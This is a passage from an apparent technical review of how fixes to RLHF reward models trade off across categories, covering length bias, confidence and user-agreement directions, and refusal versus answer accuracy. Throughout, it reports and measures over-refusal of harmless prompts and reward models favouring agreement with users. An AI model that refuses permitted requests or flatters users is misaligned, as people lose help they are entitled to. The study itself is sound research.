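The proofs do not apply directly to reward models, which are non-linear, start from a pretrained language model and learn from noisy preferences. Developers also cannot simply leave out length, because it is not a separate input. In a related experiment with handwritten digits, the gap between the two versions shrank as the training set grew, because more data left fewer directions uncovered. The theory therefore predicts that if this mechanism caused a category's loss, adding preference pairs from that category should shrink it. But adding pairs would also help if the fix had merely diluted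 that category's training data, so an improvement would not show which of the two was the cause.

Khani and Liang also show that removing one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another. In their example with two such features, removing the second raises the weight on the first from 2/3 to 1. Performance in a category can therefore fall because the reward model now relies more on a different shortcut, which works worse in that category.

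### Invariance to changes that matter

A consistency penalty has a related risk, because it trains the reward model to ignore any difference in correctness between the two versions of an answer.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this excessive invariance. They studied image classifiers trained to keep the same output under any change to an image up to a fixed size. But size is a poor guide to meaning, because a change of a given size may be harmless noise or may turn a 3 into a 5. They prove that building a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

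To test whether robust classifiers ignore meaningful changes, researchers altered handwritten digits until people saw a different digit, then checked whether the classifiers changed their answers too. In one test, which altered a small number of pixels, an ordinary classifier agreed with people on 80% of the altered images. Five robust classifiers agreed on 27% to 58%, although all six classifiers scored 99% on unaltered digits. Another classifier was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate under changes up to a certain size. On digits altered within that limit, it agreed with people 63% of the time when an algorithm made the changes and 12% when a researcher made them by hand.

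The experiments used one simple dataset and images chosen to expose the fault, so the percentages are weak evidence about reward models. Paraphrasing is also a far better way to try to preserve meaning than limiting pixel changes. But the underlying difficulty still applies, because a rewriting tool would have to be able to tell which answer was better to avoid ever changing which one was.

If the fix removed useful information, the damage would probably appear first in RewardBench's code items, where the right and wrong programs are nearly identical. For maths, evaluators can build similar pairs by changing one sign or number in a correct solution. A reward model with the fix that separates these pairs less often than its baseline has probably become too invariant, even if its score on ordinary items is unchanged.

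Tramèr and colleagues found that training on slightly rotated and shifted digits, which are still the same digits, brought robust classifiers closer to human judgement. The robust classifiers still did worse than the ordinary one, so choosing harmless rewrites may reduce the damage without preventing it.

### Removing the length direction from five reward models

Fein and colleagues removed a length direction from the hidden states of five reward models. They then measured how often each model preferred a correct maths solution to a wrong one of about 184 words. The correct solution came in a concise version of about 171 words and a verbose one of about 477. These are the accuracies, in per cent, before and after the removal:

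| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, lost 37 points on verbose solutions. Before the fix, its accuracy was at chance when solutions were similar in length, so it had no ability to judge correctness that the fix could have removed. On a benchmark where correct solutions were usually longer, the fix would have seemed very harmful.

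The four newer models have the opposite bias and often prefer a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. That is plausible, but they did not test any model both with and without such curation. They also describe checking the correct solutions before lengthening them but not afterwards, so some of the long versions may contain new errors. Removing the direction raised all four models' accuracy on verbose solutions by 2 to 19 points and barely changed their accuracy on concise ones.

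The sign of a length bias can also depend on the data used to measure it. Across RewardBench 2 as a whole, these four models' scores correlate positively with length, at 0.27 to 0.47. A developer who saw only those figures might add a length penalty, which would worsen the bias against long maths solutions. Part of the positive correlation may reflect prompts that call for long answers.

A second experiment shows how a correction fitted across prompts can reduce accuracy. Fein and colleagues applied the calibration method of Huang and colleagues to maths, with each reward model picking the best of 64 solutions to a question. Among solutions to the same question, the correlation between AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores and length rose from almost zero (0.03) to 0.15 after calibration. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, or about 29 fewer correct answers across 807 questions. Perhaps harder questions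 drew both longer solutions and lower scores, so the calibration compensated for an apparent length penalty that was really an effect of difficulty. Removing the length direction instead of calibrating left accuracy at 71.3%.

On RewardBench 2, removing the length direction lowered the five models' average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful loss because it is within their 5-point tolerance, which they chose to match the spread among the leaderboard's top models. Their appendix reports the result by model but not by category. The largest losses were 2.2 points for DeBERTa, which was already close to chance, and 1.9 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

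These averages could hide a large loss in one category. RewardBench 2 weights its six categories equally, so a 1.9-point fall in the average could come from an 11-point fall in maths alone. One category could lose almost 30 points before the average fell outside the tolerance. The experiment therefore gives little reassurance to a team that cares about a particular category.

### When the useful and harmful parts share a direction

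Fein and colleagues also tried to remove confidence bias. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a model would prefer high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the rest. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. The same change lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

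Those last two models started with the highest correlations, so their confidence directions apparently carried useful information. Removing only half of the component (α = 0.5) helped one model and did not harm the other, giving correlations of 0.33 and 0.35.

Agreement with the user proved harder to correct. The prompt included a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is 12", and Fein and colleagues removed the direction that separates agreeing with it from disagreeing. They counted wrong agreement when a model that could otherwise pick the right answer followed a wrong suggestion. They counted right agreement when a model that would otherwise have been wrong followed a correct one. These are plain averages of their results on four sets of questions, in per cent:

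| Reward model | Wrong agreement, before | After | Right agreement, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 26.5 |

Right agreement fell further than wrong agreement in every model. Wrong agreement fell significantly in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and right agreement also fell significantly in all 12. On maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse in both respects, with right agreement dropping from 96.3% to 27.6% and wrong agreement rising from 75.6% to 88.7%.

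This is similar to the maths pair in the opening example. When the reward model can't determine the correct answer, the user's suggestion may be the best evidence available. A fix that reduces the reward for agreeing with users then helps or hurts a category depending on how often users in that category are right.

A quick test can show whether the fix is likely to remove useful information before anyone applies it. Fein and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the hidden states and measured their AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. The AUCs were 0.84 to 1.00 for separating long solutions from short ones, but only 0.49 to 0.77 for separating wrong agreement from right agreement, where 0.5 is guessing. If a linear classifier can barely separate the harmful use of a feature from the helpful one, removing a single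 direction will probably reduce both.

### CoLD: a length correction built for maths

*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that length fixes are not always bad for maths. It studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, and found that they gave higher scores to steps that had been padded without any change in their logic.

CoLD computes a corrected step score

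r* = r · σ(b) − c · σ(b) − αℓ,

where r is the original type of step score, b is the output of a second model that estimates length bias, ℓ is the step's length, and c and α set the strength of the correction. In training, one penalty discourages correlation between r and length, and another term encourages correlation between b and length. Meanwhile, r · σ(b) must still predict whether each step is correct. That last requirement probably matters most here, because it gives the model a direct reason to keep whatever helps it recognise correct steps.

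Zheng and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 16 solutions to each problem and let the reward model pick one. They compared CoLD with several other corrections, including two versions of the calibration by Huang and colleagues:

| Correction | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 length | GSM-Plus accuracy (%) | GSM-Plus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 556 | 71.0 | 325 |
| Fixed length penalty | 44.8 | 495 | 71.5 | 300 |
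| Calibration, simple averages | 40.4 | 609 | 70.4 | 325 |
| Calibration, local regression | 39.0 | 591 | 69.6 | 300 |
| CoLD | 49.2 | 313 | 73.8 | 203 |

CoLD chose much shorter solutions and was right more often. Its MATH500 gain was smaller when weaker models wrote the solutions, at 0.2 points for one and 1.0 for another. The calibrations, which correct length bias and were designed for whole answers, again backfired in maths. They lowered accuracy on both benchmarks and led the reward model to choose longer solutions on MATH500.

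Zheng and colleagues warn that a plain length penalty may discard useful steps along with padding, but their evidence is thin. The table that tests CoLD's parts separately lists a MATH500 accuracy of 43.2% for the penalty alone. The main comparison lists 44.8%, the same as with no correction, and the averages printed in both tables fit this higher figure.

CoLD's success means that a length fix doesn't have to reduce maths performance. Longer solutions may be better on average across a benchmark even when longer steps in competing solutions to the same problem are mostly padding. A correction has to fit the comparisons that the reward model will make. Zheng and colleagues also report better accuracy and shorter solutions in economics, biology, philosophy and other subjects. But those questions still had definite answers and step-by-step solutions, so the result isn't evidence that CoLD would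 help with open-ended chat or refusals. Fein and colleagues were similarly cautious, and built a new length direction from chat answers before testing best-of-64 selection on chat.

### Telling useful information from a benchmark shortcut

Removing useful information affects benchmark scores in much the same way as removing a shortcut. The difference is whether the removed feature also predicts the right answer outside the benchmark.

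For maths, developers can check whether the fix removed useful information by sampling new solutions from the policy they intend to use and marking them against known answers. They can then pair right and wrong solutions to the same problem and count how often the right one is longer. If the share is close to 50%, length was only a shortcut in the benchmark, but if it is 70%, length carries information that the reward model may need.

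The next comparison uses only pairs of responses that are nearly equal in length. If the fixed model does as well as its baseline on these pairs but worse on the others, it has lost only the use of length as a cue. If it also does worse on the pairs of similar length, the fix has damaged something else, such as the ability to recognise a thorough derivation.

Another useful check is to apply the fix at several strengths and score each category separately. With direction removal, this takes no retraining, since only α changes. If maths accuracy peaks at half strength while chat accuracy keeps improving up to full strength, the two categories need different corrections. If maths accuracy falls at every strength, the direction probably contains information the model needs for maths.

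Lost length information could explain a drop in RRM's maths score, but it is unlikely to explain a drop in code, where the two answers are almost equally long. To distinguish this cause from the format shortcut, one could compare RRM with its baseline on the maths items where both answers are boxed. If RRM still did worse there, and only on pairs whose lengths differed, lost length information would be the more likely explanation.

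## Checking whether safety and helpfulness conflict over refusals

A safety score usually averages two kinds of item: prompts that call for a refusal, and prompts that only look dangerous and call for an answer. A fix that makes a reward model favour refusals more strongly raises accuracy on the first kind and lowers it on the second. The combined score can rise or fall, depending on how the benchmark weights the two. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind reveals this trade-off, but not whether it comes from a conflict between safety and helpfulness or from the model's failure to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

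### Splitting the safety score

Lambert and colleagues publish RewardBench accuracy by subset, so we can score the 490 refusal items and the 250 answer items separately. The last column below weights all 740 items equally.

| Reward model | Refusal items | Answer items | Published safety score | All items equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92.2 | 87.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.7 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 |
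| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 89.0 | 56.8 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Beaver cost model | 93.1 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 73.5 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 73.5 | 91.2 | 78.2 | 79.5 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 66.3 | 96.8 | 74.3 | 76.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 49.4 | 97.6 | 61.0 | 65.7 |
| Beaver reward model | 16.5 | 78.8 | 29.4 | 37.6 |

The Beaver cost model has a higher published safety score than Tulu 2, but it picks the refusal for about two-thirds of the harmless prompts. ArmoRM and Starling do well on both the harmful and the harmless prompts, so safety and helpfulness are compatible, at least on these items.

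The published scores also seem to contain a mistake. Lambert and colleagues say they weight the safety subsets by number of prompts, but their averages for all eight models match this weighting only if the counts for the two XSTest subsets are swapped, giving 250 to the prompts that call for a refusal and 154 to those that call for an answer. One XSTest refusal item then counts as much as 2.6 answer items, and a model that always favoured refusals would score 79% instead of 66%. The swap puts StableLM ahead of Tulu 2, which scores higher when all items count equally.

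Later studies may have used these weights too. The safety scores in *RRM*, such as 83.90, do not match any whole or half number of correct items out of 740. If *RRM* used the swapped weights, the 9B model's gain of 5.4 points could come from as few as 24 more correct XSTest refusal items or as many as 64 more correct answer items. The original item-level results would show which items account for the gain.

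### Telling a shift from a loss of judgement

For each item, let

m = r(x, refusal) − r(x, answer).

The reward model is right on a refusal item when m is positive and on an answer item when m is negative. Suppose a fix adds the same amount t to every m. If t is positive, m becomes positive on every item where it was between −t and 0. The model then gets the refusal items in that range right and the answer items wrong. The fix doesn't change how well the model tells the two kinds of prompt apart.

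The AUC measures that ability as the chance that m is higher for a random prompt that calls for a refusal than for a random prompt that calls for an answer. Adding a constant to every m doesn't change the AUC. If a fix moves the two halves in opposite directions and the AUC holds steady, the fix has mainly changed how strongly the model favours refusals. If the AUC falls, the model has become worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The calculation needs only the scores from the original benchmark run.

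When a paper reports only the two accuracies, a and b, a rough substitute is

AUC ≈ Φ([Φ⁻¹(a) + Φ⁻¹(b)]/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This assumes that m is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of prompt. XSTest is the best place to apply it, because its safe and unsafe prompts resemble each other.

According to Lambert and colleagues, the two Zephyr models, alpha and beta, differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, and the removal of refusals from that data explains the difference in safety. From alpha to beta, accuracy on XSTest refusal items falls from 79.2% to 61.7%, while accuracy on answer items rises only from 96.8% to 97.6%. Although the loss is much larger than the gain, the estimated AUC falls only from 0.97 to 0.95, which is within sampling error. A shift towards answering could add little accuracy on the answer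 items because alpha already ranked nearly all of them correctly.

A fix can also do more than shift m. For example, patterning lowered accuracy on RM-Bench's answer items far more than it raised accuracy on the refusal items, even where the styles matched. But the refusal items may also have been near their ceiling, so the accuracies alone cannot rule out that patterning only shifted m. The safety losses after training on paraphrases are harder to interpret because the published results do not report the two halves separately.

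### Misread prompts and conflicting values

One of the two problems people call a "conflict" here is that a reward model fails to tell apart prompts that call for different behaviour. For example, it should favour answering "How do I kill a Python process?" and refusing a request for help with killing a person. Getting both right doesn't require giving up any safety.

A value conflict exists when informed people who see the same prompt and answers disagree about which answer is better. One XSTest prompt asks for reasons why pregnant women should have their partners make decisions for them. Some people would want a refusal, while others would want a reply that sets out the arguments and criticises them. Interpreting the prompt more accurately would not resolve that disagreement.

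Telling these problems apart requires relabeling the safety items on which the baseline and the fixed model disagree. The sample should include changes in both directions and unchanged items for comparison. Items with small score differences are more likely to change and may also be harder for people to judge, so the unchanged items should match the changed ones in subset and in the size of the baseline's score difference, m.

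At least five annotators then choose the better answer without seeing the published label or either model's choice. They do this first on their own judgement and again, after a break, with a written policy on what to refuse. The measure of disagreement is the share of annotator pairs who chose differently. For example, a 4–1 split gives 40%, and a 3–2 split gives 60%. The results could point to several causes:

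- **Annotators mostly agree with each other and with the published label.** The model that ranks the item differently is simply wrong, and the trade-off is a reading problem.
- **They agree with each other but not with the label.** The benchmark is wrong, and a lost point may be an improvement.
- **They disagree at first but agree once they have the policy.** The labels depend on a choice that the developer can make and write down.
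- **They still disagree with the policy, and more often on changed items than on matched unchanged ones.** This is the evidence that a value conflict contributed to the uneven result.

Annotators can agree because they are following a policy, even if some of them don't think it is right. They should therefore record whether they would have chosen differently without the policy. Persistent disagreement also limits how well any single score can represent their judgments, with or without the robustness fix.

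### The historical case for a conflict

Much of the case for a built-in conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness goes back to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at Anthropic, collected separate data for each aim. For helpfulness, workers asked a language model for assistance and picked the more helpful reply. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other.

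A result below chance means that the preferences learned from one dataset are often reversed in the other, not that people disagreed about any particular prompt. A model trained only on harmful requests learns that the less forthcoming reply usually wins, but its training data doesn't show when that stops being true. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture could learn to favour help and refusals in the right places. Across models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger ones did better on both kinds of data at once and were much less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. This suggests that the problem is difficulty telling which prompts call for help and which call for refusal, and that it shrinks as models improve.

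Bai and colleagues' data collection probably made the problem worse. Workers continued harmlessness conversations from the more harmful reply, so those conversations tended to deteriorate, while helpfulness conversations tended to improve. The researchers think this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend that others have workers choose the better reply. Their main dataset was also unbalanced, with about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

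Anthropic's labels could also reflect a value conflict. Anthropic let workers use their own ideas of helpfulness and harm, and its researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. But that figure covers all kinds of comparisons, including choices between two similar replies, so it provides little evidence about refusals.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) had annotators rank two answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In its example, someone asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that complies is ranked higher for helpfulness because it is more complete and better organised, while the other is ranked higher for harmlessness. Hardly anyone would hesitate over which answer an assistant should give, so opposed rankings are not enough to show a value conflict.

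The method trains a reward model r on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness data, which also record whether each answer is harmful at all. It then trains a policy to

maximise average r(x, y), subject to average C(x, y) ≤ a set limit.

The two Beaver models in the first table come from this project. On XSTest, the cost model scores 99.4% on prompts that should be refused and 35.2% on those that should be answered, while the reward model scores 15.6% and 78.8%. The cost model's estimated AUC is about 0.93, so it distinguishes the two kinds of prompt fairly well despite strongly preferring refusals. That preference makes sense for a model that measures only harm, since a refusal is rarely more harmful than an answer. When cost is used as a limit, a harmless answer only has to be safe enough, and helpfulness can decide among the answers that meet the limit. Ranking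 answers by cost ignores whether they meet it.

Separate labels seem to have helped. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that policies trained this way significantly outperformed policies trained on a single overall preference. The training method also differed between the two, so the comparison does not show how much the labels contributed. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes, the method also offers no formal guarantee that the trained policy will meet the constraint.

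### What happens inside a mixed reward model

A more recent study returned to Anthropic's data with small reward models. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 of them from six GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models, using helpful data, harmless data or both, with three random seeds each. These are their average XSTest accuracies, with AUCs estimated from those averages:

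| Training data | Refusal items | Answer items | Average of halves | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 98.7 | 5.8 | 52.2 | 0.68 |
| Helpful only | 11.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 | 0.55 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 0.85 |

Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that the mixed models often do worse than the specialists, and take this as evidence of tension between safety and helpfulness. But on XSTest, each specialist does well on one half largely by making the same choice almost every time. The mixed models are much better at distinguishing prompts that should be refused from those that should be answered.

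Their measure of retention has the same problem. It is the share of items the mixed model ranks correctly, out of all those that at least one specialist ranks correctly. If one specialist nearly always favours refusals and the other nearly always favours answers, that set contains almost every item. The average retention of 0.62 on safety tasks therefore reflects a demanding standard, and doesn't show that 38% of a single earlier model's correct rankings were lost.

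The mixed models did poorly on RewardBench's requests for dangerous content, preferring the refusal only 41.6% of the time, against 95.8% for the harmless-only models. They did far better on requests for offensive content, at 87.0%. Perhaps this is because dangerous answers look more like ordinary help than offensive ones do.

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for a cause by identifying the most active 10% of neurons in each specialist. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons unique to either specialist lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

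They then replaced the mixed models' activity in the shared neurons with that of each specialist in turn. On safety tasks, the two replacements usually pushed accuracy in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks, there was little pattern. This is good evidence of interference in small networks, but interference does not require a value conflict. Harmless data and helpful data would push a neuron that favours refusals in opposite directions even if everyone agreed on every label.

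The specialists' chat results suggest another reason to split scores. Harmless-only models scored 64% to 74% on the adversarial LLMBar subsets, which make up most of Chat Hard, while helpful-only models scored 21% to 41%. On the easiest AlpacaEval subset, harmless-only models scored 17.8% and helpful-only models scored 87.4%. Tanwar and Atanasova credit harmlessness training with making models more robust to deceptive answers. But a general preference for plainer, less forthcoming answers would produce the same pattern. If a fix raises Chat Hard and refusal accuracy but lowers chat and answer accuracy, it may only have strengthened that preference.

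### Over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight language models and found almost no correlation (−0.03, p = 0.89) between over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests, and harmful compliance, which is helping with harmful ones. If caution always reduced helpfulness, the correlation should be negative. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are effectively independent.

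That correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata, a 7B model from India. It matches their published rates on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look risky, along with some harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. No other model refused more than about 11% of the harmless prompts. Without Airavata, the correlation is about −0.4, with a p-value of about 0.08. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is about −0.3 with all 21 models included. The data are therefore consistent with a moderate trade-off.

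Even a reliable correlation of zero would not show that a single reward model faces no trade-off. Suppose a model's over-refusal is q + t and its harmful compliance is q − t, where q reflects how badly it distinguishes the prompts and t how strongly it leans towards refusing. For any one model, changing t improves one rate exactly as much as it worsens the other. Across many models, if q and t are unrelated, the covariance of the two rates is

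variance of q − variance of t.

If reward models differ as much in overall quality (q) as in their preference for refusals (t), their safety and helpfulness scores will be uncorrelated even though every model faces a perfect trade-off between the two. A developer who changes only a model's preference for refusals changes t but not q, and therefore needs the curve showing how that model's safety and helpfulness scores change with t.

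Measurement adds further uncertainty. Two AI judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance, and noise in the harmful compliance estimates pulls correlations towards zero. The audit also measured what policies write, whereas a reward model compares existing answers.

Individual models in the audit are more informative than the correlation. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless OR-Bench prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones, so a model can have low rates of both. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal fell from 11.1% to 3.7%, while harmful compliance went from 0.30% to 0.46%, a change well within the margin of error. For these models, then, refusing less did not always mean much more harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that the rates depend on the benchmark, which is a reason to relabel items before generalising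 from any one test.

### Training with different rewards for different prompts

Two methods from 2026 are meant to reduce over-refusal by rewarding a policy differently on harmful and harmless prompts. Both build on GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, call their method Beacon. It uses ArmoRM to score each answer for safety (s), utility (u) and honesty (o). As long as the output has a valid format, the reward is

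s for a harmful prompt, and min(s, (s + u + o)/3) for a harmless one.

Suppose a refusal of a harmless request scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.7 for honesty, while a good answer scores 0.9 on all three. The refusal scores higher if only safety counts, but the harmless-prompt rule gives it 0.6 and the answer 0.9. Taking the minimum also prevents an unsafe answer from offsetting its low safety score with high utility. Beacon adds a penalty for drifting from the original policy, but only on harmless prompts. It also trains on examples of safe replies to harmful prompts.

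These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, as percentages of harmful responses in the first three rows and of refused harmless prompts in the last:

| Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 52.3 | 18.8 | 20.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 54.0 | 7.7 | 0.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 49.7 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| XSTest over-refusal | 0.4 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

Ordinary GRPO improved safety but increased over-refusal. Beacon avoided the over-refusal and did better on two of the three harm benchmarks, though slightly worse on HarmBench. The increase varied by model. Ordinary GRPO raised over-refusal only to 2.0% in Qwen3-8B and left it at 0.8% in Qwen3-4B.

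In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues (not the *RM-R1* group) removed parts of Beacon. Over-refusal was 14.4% without the category-specific reward or the drift penalty, 6.6% with only the reward, 7.8% with only the penalty, and 1.2% with both. The category-specific reward therefore helps, but it accounts for only part of the result. (The average safety errors in that test are hard to compare. The full method's average includes over-refusal, but the 2.36% reported for the version with neither part is too low to include its 14.4%.)

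In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) train SEAR, a 1.5B model that reasons before it answers. On harmful prompts, they reward the reasoning for exploring harmful possibilities, up to a cap, and separately reward the final answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they reward helpfulness. The idea is that a model that has examined the harmful interpretation of a prompt can better judge whether it applies, instead of refusing at the first sign of risk.

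Assigning each reward to its own part of the output was important. When Kim and Kumar gave the whole output the sum of both rewards, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful.

SEAR was tested for safety under two kinds of automated attack and for compliance on three sets of harmless prompts that look risky. Its combined score was 0.930, against 0.892 for training that rewarded only the safety of the answer on harmful prompts, and 0.909 for TARS-7B, a larger model from earlier work. The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the squared safety and compliance rates. Like a single safety score, it doesn't show which part improved. It also slightly favours uneven results. For example, rates of 100% and 80% score 0.906, while 90% on both scores 0.900. SEAR's reasoning may contain harmful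 material even when its answer doesn't, which matters if users can read the reasoning.

Beacon and SEAR trained policies but left the reward models that scored them unchanged, so their success is only indirect evidence about a robustness fix. It suggests that much over-refusal comes from misreading prompts, which better training can reduce without giving up safety. Both methods also require someone to sort the training prompts into harmful and harmless beforehand. That is easy for a question about a Python process, but when informed annotators still disagree about a prompt, sorting it builds one side's judgement into the reward.

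## Checking whether a single score is the limit

The limits of a single score can't explain the original *RRM* result. Liu and colleagues' models were pairwise and never scored an answer on its own, yet the 9B model still lost accuracy on reasoning. A single score is an obvious possible cause when a fix raises one category and lowers another, because a scalar reward model has to express the different standards for chat, safety and maths in one number. That limit would predict more harm in scalar models, but when Srivastava and colleagues trained both forms of the 9B model on the same data, RRM lowered safety in the pairwise form and raised it in the scalar form.

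### Why one number can be enough

If a finite set of answers to a prompt has a consistent order, so that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, we can number the answers from worst to best. Let r(x, y) be the number given to answer y for prompt x. Numbering the answers to every prompt this way gives a single function that reproduces every order. It can rank maths solutions by correctness and chat replies by tone because the prompt is one of its inputs.

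Bradley-Terry training adds no obstacle to using a single score, because each term of the loss compares the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The loss therefore never compares a good poem with a correct proof. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model as many Bradley-Terry models, one per prompt, that share weights.

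A reward model doesn't need to put all responses in a full order to do perfectly on RewardBench or RM-Bench. A function that gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would score 100% in all four RewardBench categories and on all nine comparisons for each RM-Bench item. A mixed result on these benchmarks therefore shows only that training did not find a better function, not that a single score is insufficient.

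A developer can build a function that outputs a single score from two existing scalar models, using the baseline's score for maths and code prompts and the fixed model's score for everything else. The two models may use different scales, but this doesn't matter if every comparison is between responses to the same prompt. The combined function keeps the better model's accuracy in every category.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) puts the opposing case. A Bradley-Terry model compresses many dimensions of quality into one score, ideally

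r(x, y) ≈ w · z,

where z lists the answer's merits on each dimension and w gives their weights. The compression does lose something, because a score of 3 doesn't reveal whether an answer is accurate but rude or polite but wrong. But ranking suffers only if w has to be the same for every prompt.

### A length weight that depends on the prompt

The earlier length example shows why this matters. Its score was q + w × length, and once the wrong maths solution had a q of 1, no fixed w could rank both the chat pair and the maths pair correctly. Replacing w with a weight w(x) that is 0 for chat and 0.5 for maths repairs both:

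| Pair | w(x) | Score of better answer | Score of worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0 | 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 × 3 = 0 |
| Maths, original | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4 |
| Maths, harder version | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 |

A reward model that outputs a single score can still apply different standards to different kinds of prompt, as long as it can recognise which kind it has been given. A flat length penalty applies the same correction to every prompt, so if adding one helps some categories and harms others, the uniform correction is more likely to be the cause than the single score.

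### Shared weights and finite capacity

The argument so far covers which functions exist but not which of them training finds. All categories share a reward model's limited number of weights, so training that improves chat can change weights the model also uses for maths. Tanwar and Atanasova's results on small networks suggest the same for helpful and harmless data.

Extra outputs would not remove this kind of interference, because they would share every layer beneath them. A larger model might reduce it, since Bai and colleagues found that larger models handled mixed data better. If capacity is the problem, the drop in score should shrink as the model grows. RRM's drop in reasoning was instead larger at 9B (4.0 points) than at 2B (2.2 points), although the 2B figure could be noise.

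### Preferences that form a cycle

A single score can't represent preferences that have no consistent order. Suppose a developer compares three answers and prefers whichever of two wins on at least two of three criteria. From best to worst, the answers rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so any single score gets at least one of those comparisons wrong.

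*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) mentions cycles as a known weakness of Bradley-Terry models. But the paper's model, ArmoRM, can't represent a cycle either, because it combines its scores into one number before ranking. Representing a cycle requires a model that reads both answers together, or a rule that compares the separate scores directly.

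A single score can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cyclic group of three answers. If annotators compare all three pairs in every group, and a share c of the groups are cyclic, the score can be right on up to 1 − c/3 of the comparisons. A ceiling of 96% would therefore require 12% of the groups to be cyclic. The same ceiling would apply to a baseline that also gives a single score, so it couldn't explain why the model with the fix scores lower than the baseline. Careless annotation also produces cycles (coin flips would make a quarter of the groups cyclic), so developers should repeat the comparisons before treating a cycle as a real preference.

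### Annotators with different hidden criteria

A more common problem is that annotators apply different criteria, and the reward model's input doesn't show which ones each annotator used. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions.

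They prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. For n answers, the Borda count of answer a is

BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum over all answers b of P(annotators prefer a to b),

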